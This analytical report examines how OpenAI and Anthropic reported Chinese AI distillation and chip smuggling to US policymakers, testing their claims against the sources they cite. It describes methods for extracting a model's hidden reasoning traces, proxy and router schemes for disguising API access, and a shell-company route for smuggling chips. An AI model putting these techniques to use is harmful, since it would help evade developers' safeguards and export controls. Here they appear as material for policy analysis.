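# AI developers' reports to US policymakers about foreign distillation and chip smuggling

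## What are distillation and chip smuggling, and who hears reports of them?

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Chip smuggling means moving advanced AI chips to a buyer or country without the licence that US law requires. Since early 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have told US officials and members of Congress that Chinese AI companies use distillation to copy American models and smuggling to obtain American chips. Both companies compete with the firms they accuse and have views on what Washington should do about them.

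### How distillation works

Google researchers introduced distillation in 2015, for models that recognised images and speech. A small "student" model learned from the probabilities that a large "teacher" model gave to every possible answer, rather than from the right answer alone. A student shown a picture of a husky therefore also learned that "wolf" was nearly right and "teapot" was not. Customers of a commercial model generally get only text, but that is enough for much of what people now call distillation.

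The distiller starts with many thousands of prompts that call for a skill its own model lacks, such as repairing faulty code. It sends them to the teacher through an API, the connection that lets customers' software use a model, and stores each answer with its prompt. Anthropic counts distillation in exchanges, each consisting of one prompt and its answer. The distiller then discards the bad answers and trains the student on the rest. Training adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that when it receives the same prompt it gives a higher probability to each successive word of the teacher's answer. With enough examples, the student begins to respond to new prompts of that sort much as the teacher would.

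An answer is more useful as training data when it comes with the reasoning behind it. Many models write out a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that precedes the answer, but developers usually hide the full trace from users. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, lists ways distillers try to obtain this reasoning. They ask for it along with the answer, or they submit a draft chain of reasoning and have the teacher model criticise and improve it. It is doubtful how much of the hidden trace these methods recover. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that no evidence shows distillers obtaining full nonpublic traces. A model asked to explain a finished answer may give plausible reasoning that differs from what it actually used, though this text can still be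 useful for training a student model.

The teacher can also mark the student's work. Suppose the distiller asks the student how long a train was moving if it left at 14:10, arrived at 17:45 and stood still for 20 minutes on the way. The student makes two attempts. In the first, it calculates a journey of 3 hours 35 minutes, subtracts the stop and answers 3 hours 15 minutes. In the second, it doesn't subtract the stop and answers 3 hours 35 minutes. The distiller sends both attempts to the teacher with a marking scheme that gives one point for the length of the journey, one for subtracting the stop and one for the correct result. The first attempt earns three points and the second earns one. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, then makes the student more likely to write answers like the first, which scored above the average of two, and less likely to write answers like the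 second.

A calculator could have marked that sum, but a strong model is useful for marking work that can't be checked mechanically, such as an essay or a plan. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the Chinese company DeepSeek using Claude for this kind of grading. The sum example also shows why the number of exchanges is a rough measure of copying. Marking the two attempts separately would take two exchanges for one question, and neither would have to contain a solution written by the teacher.

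Distillation does not give the distiller the teacher's weights. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, told senators in April 2026 that distillation "cannot be used to 'steal' an AI model wholesale" (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). Distillation speeds up or replaces some stages of training, and the distiller still needs chips and engineers for the others.

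### Permission, contracts and the unsettled law

Developers routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Academics also distil commercial models for research, mostly without objection as long as they are not building a competitor. The National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency called distillation "a legitimate and useful technique" in the same September 2026 joint advisory that condemned Chinese practice, as Kobie reported in *What is AI distillation?* (2026).

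Adversarial distillation is distillation done without the permission of the stronger model's owner and against its terms of use. The term applies whatever the distiller's nationality. Elon Musk conceded in court in 2026 that his American company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and added that AI companies generally distil one another's models. American developers say the Chinese campaigns differ in their scale and concealment. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but a Chinese laboratory can get access through a proxy service, a reseller that hides its customers' identities and locations. Because any single prompt may look innocent, Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of near-identical requests from accounts that act in concert. The developer holds the logs needed to detect this pattern, so it is best placed to report a campaign, but outsiders have little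 means of checking its account.

Distillation that violates a developer's terms of service is a breach of contract. According to Toner, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each concluded that the campaigns they detected violated their terms. *AI distillation and the law*, published by Monash Lens, calls contract law "the real battleground". But it is difficult to sue for breach of contract when the other party is abroad and opened its accounts under false names.

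Outside contract law, developers' legal rights against distillers are unsettled. Copyright offers them little protection. Philipp (2026) finds in *From Prompt to Clone* that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright, and Sokhansanj notes that US law does not recognise an AI system as an author. Commentators disagree about trade secrets. Sokhansanj thinks a claim is very unlikely to succeed because anyone with an account can get ordinary outputs. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out the opposing theory that the secret is everything the model has learned, at a cost of billions of dollars, and that the owner chose to offer only controlled access to it. Toner mentions a narrower possibility, that a distiller who recreates a competitor's training data may have acquired a trade secret by improper means.

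The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, may reach further. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a service's terms has generally not been enough on its own to create liability. But Sokhansanj considers the most promising ground for legal action to be the use of false credentials to regain access after the provider has closed an account.

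Congress had not filled the legal gap by late 2026. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) judged existing statutes probably inadequate against coordinated, state-affiliated copying. That bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April, but *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging its passage in mid-November. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) criticizes the government for calling Chinese training on American outputs a malicious attack while the Justice Department, in September, defended training on copyrighted text as fair use. Developers with no sure remedy in court have a reason to take their complaints to the government.

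### Chips, licences and shell companies

Training and running a leading AI model takes many specialised chips, and the best are designed in the US. US export controls require a licence to sell certain goods, including advanced AI chips, to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces them. The chip controls are meant to keep adversaries from building AI that would help with weapons development, intelligence and cyber operations, and to preserve an American lead in AI.

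BIS's broadest measure was the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set worldwide licensing rules for AI chips and limited sales by country. According to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, the rule placed almost no restrictions on 18 close allies, capped sales to most other countries and barred sales of advanced chips to arms-embargoed states such as China and Russia. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule as too complex. Controls on chips for China predated the rule and did not depend on it.

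BIS can also restrict particular buyers through the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may receive US goods only under licence. Because the list identifies organisations by name, a new company can get round it. To address this, the model theft bill would require Commerce to consider listing affiliates in which a distiller holds 50 per cent or more, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation.

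In a typical smuggling route, a buyer in China who cannot get a licence might arrange for someone to register a company in a Southeast Asian country, with a director and a postal address but no real business. The company orders servers containing controlled chips and signs a statement that it will use them locally. The seller checks the company's name against the Entity List and finds nothing. Once the servers arrive, a freight agent repacks them, describes them as something else and sends them on to China. The first shipment can look legitimate on paper, but the false statement and the unlicensed shipment to China make it smuggling. Warning signs include a customer founded a few weeks earlier or an order too large for the electricity supply at the delivery address.

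A model developer has its own logs when someone distils its model. It is not normally a party to sales of smuggled chips, so for evidence of smuggling it usually relies on court records, press reports, market contacts or inference from what a Chinese company has built.

A strong Chinese model trained on American chips is not by itself evidence of smuggling, because a Chinese company can also rent chips abroad. The chips stay in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and the customer sends its work there over the internet. No chip reaches a forbidden country, so nobody has smuggled anything. Renting can still require a licence. In guidance issued in 2025, the Commerce Department warned exporters that they might need one if they knew that a model trained on their chips could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China.

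Anthropic links distillation to chip smuggling. It argues that Chinese laboratories' progress depends in significant part on copied capabilities and that large-scale copying requires advanced chips, so distillation strengthens the case for export controls. By this reasoning, a report of distillation is also an argument for a policy Anthropic already supported.

### How a developer can inform the government

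| Channel | Voluntary? | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on a proposed or new rule | Yes | Normally, apart from confidential business details |
| Letter to Congress | Usually | If the sender or recipient releases it, or someone leaks it |
| Testimony to Congress | Usually, though committees can issue subpoenas | Yes, unless the hearing is closed |
| Private briefing | Usually | Seldom |
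| Alert to an agency | Usually | Seldom, unless the company or agency announces it |
| Incident report required by law | No | Depends on the statute |

A public comment suits a company that wants to change a rule, since the agency has asked for opinions and will keep a record of them. A letter to Congress lets the company choose when to write and to whom. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent one to the House select committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, usually called the House China committee. The committee investigates and recommends policy, while other committees handle the legislation. Testifying to the committee that April, Mahmood cited the letter alongside DeepSeek's R1, the early 2025 model at the centre of the first widely publicised accusation. Defense One (2026) quoted from the letter in its news coverage. The public learned of another letter in June,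 in which Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of copying Claude, because Reuters had seen it. Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), published in the Chinese state-run Global Times, acknowledges that Reuters was the source.

Briefings and alerts are harder to trace. The NSA's AI Security Center and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation both run small voluntary programmes that let companies share signs of misuse. Anthropic says it has passed technical indicators of distillation to "relevant authorities", without naming them. The model theft bill would add another voluntary channel, which would be confidential, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. If a company used it, the government might have a good deal of information that nobody else could check.

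Laws that require incident reports, such as California's 2025 act on frontier AI, define which events companies must report and set the deadline. When Toner testified, federal law left companies far more choice. They shared or withheld information about how fast AI was advancing "on the timeline and in the format that they find most convenient". Toner also warned them against using intellectual property as an excuse for withholding what governments need to know about risk.

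That freedom raises the suspicion that developers readily report a competitor's wrongdoing but are slow to report their own. Testing this requires comparing two kinds of statement to government. A report on a rival, such as an accusation against DeepSeek, concerns wrongdoing by a competitor or those who supply it. A report on oneself concerns the developer's own breach, misuse of its models or safety failure, and would include an admission that an intruder entered the company's systems.

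Speed is measured by the reporting lag, the time between when a company learns of an event and when it first tells the government. Detail depends on whether the report gives names, dates, quantities and the grounds for its conclusions. Outside pressure means that a journalist, a victim, an investigator or a legal deadline had already forced the company to act. Private briefings make all three harder to judge, because a company may have told officials about a failure months before the public heard of it. Any assessment has to allow for this in the company's reports on rivals too.

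The claim to be tested is that OpenAI and Anthropic report on rivals sooner, in more detail and with less outside pressure than they report on themselves. The claim is false if they disclose their own failures just as quickly, fully and voluntarily.

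## What did OpenAI tell officials about DeepSeek?

Liang Wenfeng, who runs a Chinese hedge fund called High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in 2023. Few people outside the industry had heard of it until 20 January 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this approach four months earlier in its o1 models, which it charged for, while DeepSeek gave R1 away. DeepSeek also said that training had cost under $6 million, though according to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* the figure covered only a final training run. On 27 January investors sold off technology shares, wiping almost $1 trillion from the companies' market value. If DeepSeek had matched OpenAI for so little money, OpenAI's far larger spending was hard to justify. OpenAI therefore had an interest in another explanation,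 that DeepSeek had saved money by copying.

### The first accusation and the autumn before it

On 28 January David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he did not describe the evidence. OpenAI responded that it was "aware of and reviewing indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", and promised to share information as it learned more. Both remarks appear in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). OpenAI was a little firmer with the Financial Times, saying it had seen "some evidence" of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, according to the summary in OODA Loop's *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model*. It declined to produce that evidence, Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train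 its competitor using 'distillation'*.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that in the autumn of 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, saw people taking large amounts of data out through OpenAI's API. The researchers thought these people might have ties to DeepSeek, and Microsoft told OpenAI. Bloomberg used the word "exfiltrating", which suggests a break-in, but any paying customer can use the API. The sources thought the activity might breach OpenAI's terms of service or be an attempt to get round OpenAI's limits on how much data a customer could obtain.

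The Financial Times reported that accounts OpenAI and Microsoft believed to be DeepSeek's then lost access in 2024, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of using data without permission, fails to see irony*. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*, which combines the two newspapers' reporting, dates the blocking to the autumn. So OpenAI very probably knew of suspicious use before R1 made DeepSeek famous, although the best evidence for this comes from anonymous sources. The American agencies behind the September 2026 advisory also date Chinese distillation campaigns to "at least late 2024", according to CyberScoop.

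It is less clear when OpenAI first told the government. *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, a later Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, says OpenAI raised its concerns privately soon after R1 came out. If it raised them with officials, and if Microsoft's warning came between late September and late December, the reporting lag was about one to four months. An earlier private briefing would make it shorter. Sacks's remark may mean that someone had told the White House something by 28 January, or he may simply have heard what reporters were hearing.

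In the autumn, OpenAI may have seen only a few customers who seemed to be breaking the rules, and it closed their accounts, as online businesses usually do. It would have had little to tell officials until a DeepSeek model appeared that might have benefited from the rule-breaking. This could explain the lag of one to four months, which can look like opportunism because OpenAI spoke up only once DeepSeek threatened its business. OpenAI also did not choose the timing of its first public statement about DeepSeek. It was replying to Sacks, and reporters already had the story from other people.

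### A submission to the White House without distillation

In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was collecting proposals for an AI Action Plan. OpenAI's vice president of global affairs sent it a 15-page submission on 13 March (Lehane, 2025), six weeks after the company had promised more information about DeepSeek. The submission never mentions distillation.

Lehane also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". He said its models were a risk in critical infrastructure because the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate them to cause harm. He said Chinese law required DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand, and that it used such data to train more capable systems for the party's use. He also said DeepSeek's models were more likely to explain how to commit identity fraud or steal intellectual property. In his view, this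 reflected a party that saw violations of American intellectual property rights as "a feature, not a flaw", which is the closest the submission comes to accusing DeepSeek of copying. Elsewhere Lehane warned of Chinese theft of model weights and chip designs, which is different from collecting a model's answers.

None of these allegations depended on what OpenAI had seen in its own systems. Anyone can check the claim about harmful instructions by questioning the model, and Lehane linked to tests by the technology company Cisco. The warning about compulsion is an inference from Chinese law and would apply to any AI company in China. The allegation of state control is the most doubtful. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* found no direct evidence for it and noted that High-Flyer owned and controlled DeepSeek. A month later the House China committee, which was critical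 of DeepSeek, listed several ties between the company and the Chinese state but concluded that Liang had "effective control".

Lehane's omission of distillation from the submission is odd. Lehane marked the submission for publication and stated that it contained nothing confidential, which might explain why it gives no results from an unfinished review, but not why it leaves out even the suspicion that OpenAI had already shared with the press. The omission also counts against the idea that developers bring up a rival's wrongdoing whenever it might help their lobbying, since Lehane used DeepSeek's success to argue for the policies OpenAI wanted without making the accusation that would have hurt DeepSeek most.

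### What the House committee heard

OpenAI's findings became public on 16 April 2025, when the House Select Committee on the CCP published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The third of its four findings is cautiously titled "DeepSeek's Potential Unauthorized Distillation of U.S. AI Models". The text under that heading mixes a letter from OpenAI, conversations with unnamed people in the industry and the committee's own judgement, and later accounts have often failed to distinguish between them.

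The committee quotes one paragraph of OpenAI's letter. In it, OpenAI wrote that its review had found that DeepSeek employees "circumvented guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs" and used its models to grade other models' answers and to filter and transform training data. OpenAI also said that R1 sometimes reasoned and phrased things in ways that resembled its own models. It said DeepSeek had "likely" used leading open-source models to generate training data too, which OpenAI's terms would not have prohibited. Outside the quotation, the committee says OpenAI told it that DeepSeek had deployed a model replicating the o-series, the line that began with o1, before any American laboratory did.

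The remark about reasoning outputs matters because OpenAI hides the full reasoning traces of its o1 models, partly to keep them from competitors. The Information's *OpenAI's Latest Rivals Are Getting Help From… OpenAI* cites an unnamed person who had spoken to OpenAI researchers and said they believed some rivals were training on o1's reasoning. If DeepSeek had obtained the hidden traces, it would have taken something OpenAI withheld from every customer. But "reasoning outputs" could also mean the explanations a model gives when asked, and the quoted paragraph does not make clear which OpenAI meant.

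OpenAI could tell from its records of prompts and answers whether someone had asked its model to grade a batch of answers. Identifying who had asked would be harder, since the committee says DeepSeek's staff used aliases. The paragraph doesn't explain how OpenAI identified them. Finding out what they did with the results would be harder still. OpenAI wrote that reasoning outputs "can be used" for distillation, but not that DeepSeek had trained R1 on them.

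The resemblance between the models is weak evidence by itself. People have been posting ChatGPT's answers online since 2022, so a model trained on web pages can come to resemble ChatGPT even if its developer never queried OpenAI's models. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek has stated that it trained V3-Base, the model R1 was built on, only on web pages and e-books.

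Outsiders can't analyze the letter much further. The committee's footnote describes it only as a document on file, with no date or signatory. The quoted paragraph doesn't include the number of accounts or exchanges, or when any of the activity took place. The committee also doesn't say whether it requested the letter or OpenAI volunteered it, so readers can't tell how much outside pressure OpenAI was under.

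The report's most vivid details have no clear connection to OpenAI. According to the committee, DeepSeek's staff bought "dozens of accounts" under aliases and used "a sophisticated network of international banking channels" to conceal the payments. The committee doesn't footnote this passage, but CyberScoop attributes it to the meetings with industry leaders, who told the committee they had "high confidence" in these claims. Some of those leaders may have worked for OpenAI, but nobody has attributed the claims about aliases or banking channels to the company on the record. The committee's finding on chips relied on an estimate of DeepSeek's stock from the analytics firm SemiAnalysis, not on OpenAI.

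The committee said it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to create "an imitation AI model", copying leading American models and breaking their owners' terms of service. The phrase "highly likely" is the committee's own, and the claim is larger than any in the quoted paragraph. The executive summary goes further, calling the techniques "unlawful" and describing them as "stealing". But the only rules the committee cites in its distillation finding are OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers to build competing models from its outputs or to extract data by automated means.

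The accusation lost some of its hedging as it was repeated. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained on "material unlawfully obtained from U.S. AI models". "We now know this tool exploited U.S. AI models," said the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' version, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), kept the word "likely". DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the report, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses 'Profound' Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025). A year later, in support of new testimony, Mahmood quoted back to the same committee its "highly likely" finding, which had begun largely as a claim by interested companies.

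### The memo of February 2026

OpenAI wrote to the committee again on 12 February 2026, and this time its allegations were public within a day. Seetharaman and Arámburo (2026) of Reuters reported in *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* that they had seen the memo. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, wrote in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) that OpenAI had released it publicly.

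OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. Its 2025 letter had concerned guardrails inside the models, while the new memo was more about how DeepSeek's staff gained access to them. OpenAI said it had observed accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways round its access restrictions, including third-party routers that disguised where requests came from. It also wrote that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access US AI models" and collect outputs for distillation automatically. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes both passages. According to FDD, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek had relied on unauthorised resellers, and raised the possibility of attempts to override ChatGPT's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons.

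Disguised access is hard to attribute. OpenAI can see that a request came through a router that hides its origin, but the better the disguise works, the less OpenAI can tell about who sent it. OpenAI may have had other evidence, such as payment records or a user's mistake, and may have had good reason not to publish it, since DeepSeek would then know what to hide next time. Without that evidence, outsiders have to trust OpenAI's attribution.

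OpenAI was most definite about the code. It wrote "we also know", whereas in January 2025 it had been "reviewing indications". A company can tell from its logs that a program, rather than a person, is sending requests. It normally can't tell from them who wrote the program or whether it also queries other companies' models, so OpenAI must have had another source or inferred part of this, though it doesn't say which in the quoted sentence.

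OpenAI also indicated to the committee that its defences had fallen short. Bloomberg, in a story carried by the Taipei Times (2026), took the memo to mean that efforts to block distillation had "failed to eliminate the problem", and FDD wrote that DeepSeek had carried on throughout the previous year. Companies don't usually like telling Congress that their controls don't fully work, which makes this part of the memo easier to believe. But the admission also partly served OpenAI's interest, because a company that could stop distillation alone would have a weak case for government help.

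OpenAI's published sentences give no dates for the new observations, so it is impossible to calculate how long OpenAI took to report them. The memo arrived at a useful time. According to FDD, DeepSeek was reportedly preparing another major model, and a new accusation would affect how Washington received it. Bloomberg also pointed to distillation's threat to OpenAI's business.

On the same day, Google published its own account of "distillation attacks" on its Gemini models, in which commercially motivated actors sent thousands of prompts to learn how the models worked. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* noted that Google named none of them, which shows that a company could warn about distillation without accusing a particular rival. By naming DeepSeek, OpenAI gave officials a company to investigate, but they could not test its conclusion. Chairman Moolenaar appeared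 to accept it, saying that Chinese companies would go on exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

The table sorts the main claims by how OpenAI could know them. "First-hand" claims are those that OpenAI or Microsoft could have based on its own records, whether or not it has published those records.

| Statement | First-hand | Inferred | Beyond an outsider's reach |
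|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks to the press, January 2025 | Heavy data collection through the API; account closures | DeepSeek's involvement | The accounts and their logs |
| Submission to the White House, March 2025 | Nothing about DeepSeek from OpenAI's own systems | State control; the risk of sabotage on the party's orders | What DeepSeek does with its users' data |
| Letter in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, April 2025 | Requests for reasoning, grading and data filtering | The senders' employer; any contribution to R1 | The review and the full letter |
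| Memo to the House China committee, February 2026 | Disguised access; automated collection | The users' employer; the authorship of the code | The logs and the grounds for naming DeepSeek |

### OpenAI's own use of other people's work

OpenAI drew a good deal of mockery for objecting when somebody trained on text from OpenAI, because it had trained its own models on enormous quantities of text from the web, much of it without permission. 404 Media ran the headline *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole*. After the House report came out, Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat* said that "there is no violin small enough for OpenAI". CyberScoop noted more soberly that OpenAI and other American companies faced numerous lawsuits over intellectual property in their training data.

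OpenAI's answer has to be pieced together from its statements on copyright and distillation. In the March 2025 submission, Lehane defended OpenAI's training as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. He argued that OpenAI's models extract patterns from existing works and make something "wholly new and different" that doesn't erode the works' commercial value. OpenAI doesn't object to distillation itself. It lets business customers distil its models on its own platform, as Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually* acknowledged. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that the problem arises when customers build "your own model for your own purposes", a remark that ITPro's *DeepSeek accused of training its models on OpenAI's content* repeated. In the February 2026 memo,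 OpenAI objected to "imitation frontier AI models that replicate our capabilities". Taken together, these statements mean that a developer may learn from other people's work to make something different but not to make a substitute.

That principle doesn't distinguish the two cases as clearly as OpenAI needs it to. A student model also learns patterns from its teacher's answers and can produce text that the teacher never wrote. Publishers also fear that ChatGPT will substitute for their work, because someone who gets the substance of a news story from it has less reason to visit the newspaper that paid for the reporting.

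OpenAI has a stronger case on consent and concealment. If its account is right, DeepSeek's employees violated its terms of service and hid who they were. A novelist whose book OpenAI used for training had no such contract with OpenAI. The novelist might reply that this is the grievance, because OpenAI could write its own terms and close the accounts of people who ignored them, while authors had no comparable way to refuse.

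Lehane's use of DeepSeek in the copyright argument makes OpenAI's position look worse. In the March submission, he predicted that Chinese developers would have "unfettered access to data", including copyrighted works, and that if American companies lost their fair-use access, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI was thus citing DeepSeek as a reason it should be free to learn from other people's work, yet by mid-April the committee was publishing OpenAI's complaint about what DeepSeek had learned from OpenAI.

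The charge of hypocrisy is relevant to whether officials should call distillation theft or treat it as a dispute between companies in an industry where copying is common, though not to whether DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI told the press in January 2025 that Chinese companies "and others" were constantly trying to distil American models. Musk made his admission about xAI in court when questioned by OpenAI's lawyer, in a suit he had brought against OpenAI. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* reproduces the exchange and says it is very likely that most smaller startups and research groups have distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini models to some degree. OpenAI took its complaint about DeepSeek to Congress, though a committee on China would have had little use for a complaint about an American company.

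## What did Anthropic tell officials about chip smuggling?

On 29 April 2025, Anthropic told the Commerce Department that leading Chinese laboratories had been "forced to stockpile and smuggle advanced American chips" to stay close to the frontier. It made the claim in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), written in support of the Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect on 15 May. Anthropic argued that the United States needed to license chip sales worldwide because shell companies in third countries were buying chips for China.

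In the comment, Anthropic reported no smuggling that it had observed itself, whereas OpenAI had drawn on its own records for its letter. Anthropic cited three technology publications, two news organisations and two research firms, all of which Commerce officials could have read on their own. The advantage is that outsiders can check Anthropic's sources, while they have never seen OpenAI's records.

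| Claim in the comment | Source cited | Figure given |
|---|---|---|
| Leading Chinese laboratories stockpile and smuggle advanced chips | Research firm, January 2025 | None |
| Smugglers hid processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" | Technology website, December 2022 | None |
| Smugglers packed GPUs with live lobsters | Technology magazine, November 2023 | None |
| Chinese firms keep setting up shell companies in third countries | Research firm, October 2024 | None |
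| A South Korean company sent banned chips to China | Technology website, February 2024 | 53,000 chips, $12 million |
| Firms in Singapore sent servers to DeepSeek | News agency, March 2025 | $390 million |
| Several smuggling operations regularly make very large deals | Technology news site, January 2025 | Over $100 million a deal |

The broadest of these accusations is against leading laboratories, and its only footnote cites a SemiAnalysis article about DeepSeek. The House committee had also relied on SemiAnalysis for its estimate of DeepSeek's chips, so officials who read both documents might have thought that Anthropic and the committee had reached the same conclusion independently. Anthropic cited the Rhodium Group, a research firm, on shell companies but did not name any of the companies.

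The next day, Anthropic repeated the main claims in a public post on its website, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), without adding evidence. In 2026 it linked distillation to smuggling, but this was an inference about what copiers need, not a report of smuggling it had seen.

### Baby bumps and lobsters

Anthropic told officials about the baby bumps and the lobsters to illustrate smugglers' "creative methods". Both stories are true, but neither involved AI chips.

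In *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate*, Combs followed the footnotes to the original articles. The first reported that Chinese customs officers had found 202 Intel processors and nine mobile phones inside a woman's false pregnant belly. TechSpot's *Woman tries to enter China with over 200 Intel CPUs* used a photograph to identify the chips as desktop processors in Intel's LGA 1700 package. These run ordinary PC software, while developers train large AI models on thousands of far more powerful chips, mostly GPUs (processors first designed for graphics).

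The GPUs found with live lobsters were inexpensive graphics cards, not the AI chips that a reader of Anthropic's comment would imagine. Customs officers in Hong Kong found 70 of them and about 280 kilograms of lobsters in a van that was supposed to be empty. According to PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs*, the cards were Nvidia Quadro K2200s, a model launched in 2014 that sold for $160. All 70 would have cost $11,200 new, less than half the price of one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023. Anthropic's comment puts the price of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million, or roughly $23,500 each.

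Both cases also probably had nothing to do with American export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Smugglers Hid 70 Graphics Cards Among 617 Pounds of Live Lobster* described the van shipment as an attempt to get the cards out of Hong Kong duty-free. The woman was trying to get past Chinese customs, which enforces China's import rules and has no reason to enforce American restrictions on sales to China. Combs called both examples "somewhat dated" and said the hardware was nowhere near as powerful as AI chips.

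### The South Korean chips

Anthropic also described a "major smuggling operation" that had sent 53,000 banned American chips, worth $12 million, to China through a South Korean company between August 2020 and August 2023.

At $12 million for 53,000 chips, each was worth about $226. An H100 costs around a hundred times as much by Anthropic's figures, so these cannot have been leading AI chips. According to the article Anthropic cited, Tom's Hardware's *Chip smuggling operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China*, they converted analog signals to digital ones, and governments had restricted them since 2020 because they might be useful in weapons of mass destruction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, dates the Commerce Department's first controls on advanced chips in general to October 2022, more than two years after the smuggling began.

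Even $226 per chip is probably too high. The Korea Times' *2 Koreans caught for suspected smuggling of US chips to China* (2024) cites customs agency figures that value all 96,000 chips at 13.9 billion won and the 53,000 controlled ones at 11.8 billion. At the exchange rate in that article, the controlled chips were worth about $8.8 million, or $167 each. Tom's Hardware valued the 53,000 chips at $11.6 million, whereas Thubron's *South Korean company smuggled $11.6 million worth of US-made chips into China* gave that value for all 96,000. The Tom's Hardware headline rounded the sum up to $12 million, and Anthropic repeated that figure.

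The case does show how goods can reach China through a friendly country. The Asia Business Daily's *Domestic Dealer Company Smuggling 'Semiconductor IC Chips' to China Caught by Customs* describes how a dealer got round the requirement that buyers name the final user and promise not to re-export. A Korean maker of telecommunications equipment, working with the dealer, ordered more chips than it needed, and the dealer sent the surplus to China by air in small packages labelled as samples. A smuggler of AI chips might use a similar method, although servers are harder to pass off as samples.

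Anthropic presented the Korean and Singaporean cases as part of a smuggling trade that showed "the critical importance of U.S. computing power" to Chinese AI. The Korean case involved signal converters, which do not supply computing power for AI, so only the Singaporean case could support that conclusion.

### The servers in Singapore

Anthropic wrote that Singaporean prosecutors had alleged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. It cited a Reuters report that The Edge Malaysia also published, as *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). According to the report, prosecutors had charged three men with deceiving the American server makers Dell and Super Micro about where their servers would end up, and put the transactions at $390 million. Singapore's news media had connected the servers to DeepSeek, but the prosecutors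 had not.

On 3 March 2025, eight weeks before Anthropic filed its comment, Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, took questions about servers that investigators thought might contain Nvidia chips. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), he said that the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and that officials did not know whether they had gone any further. When a reporter asked whether any had reached China, and DeepSeek in particular, he said there was some basis for assuming they had left Malaysia but declined to speculate.

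This is the most serious mistake in the comment. The other weak examples exaggerate the relevance of real events to AI. Here Anthropic told the department enforcing export controls that prosecutors had accused a named competitor of receiving the servers, which its own source contradicted. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this deliberately, and someone reading the Reuters report in a hurry could have conflated the two statements, but the mistake favoured Anthropic's argument.

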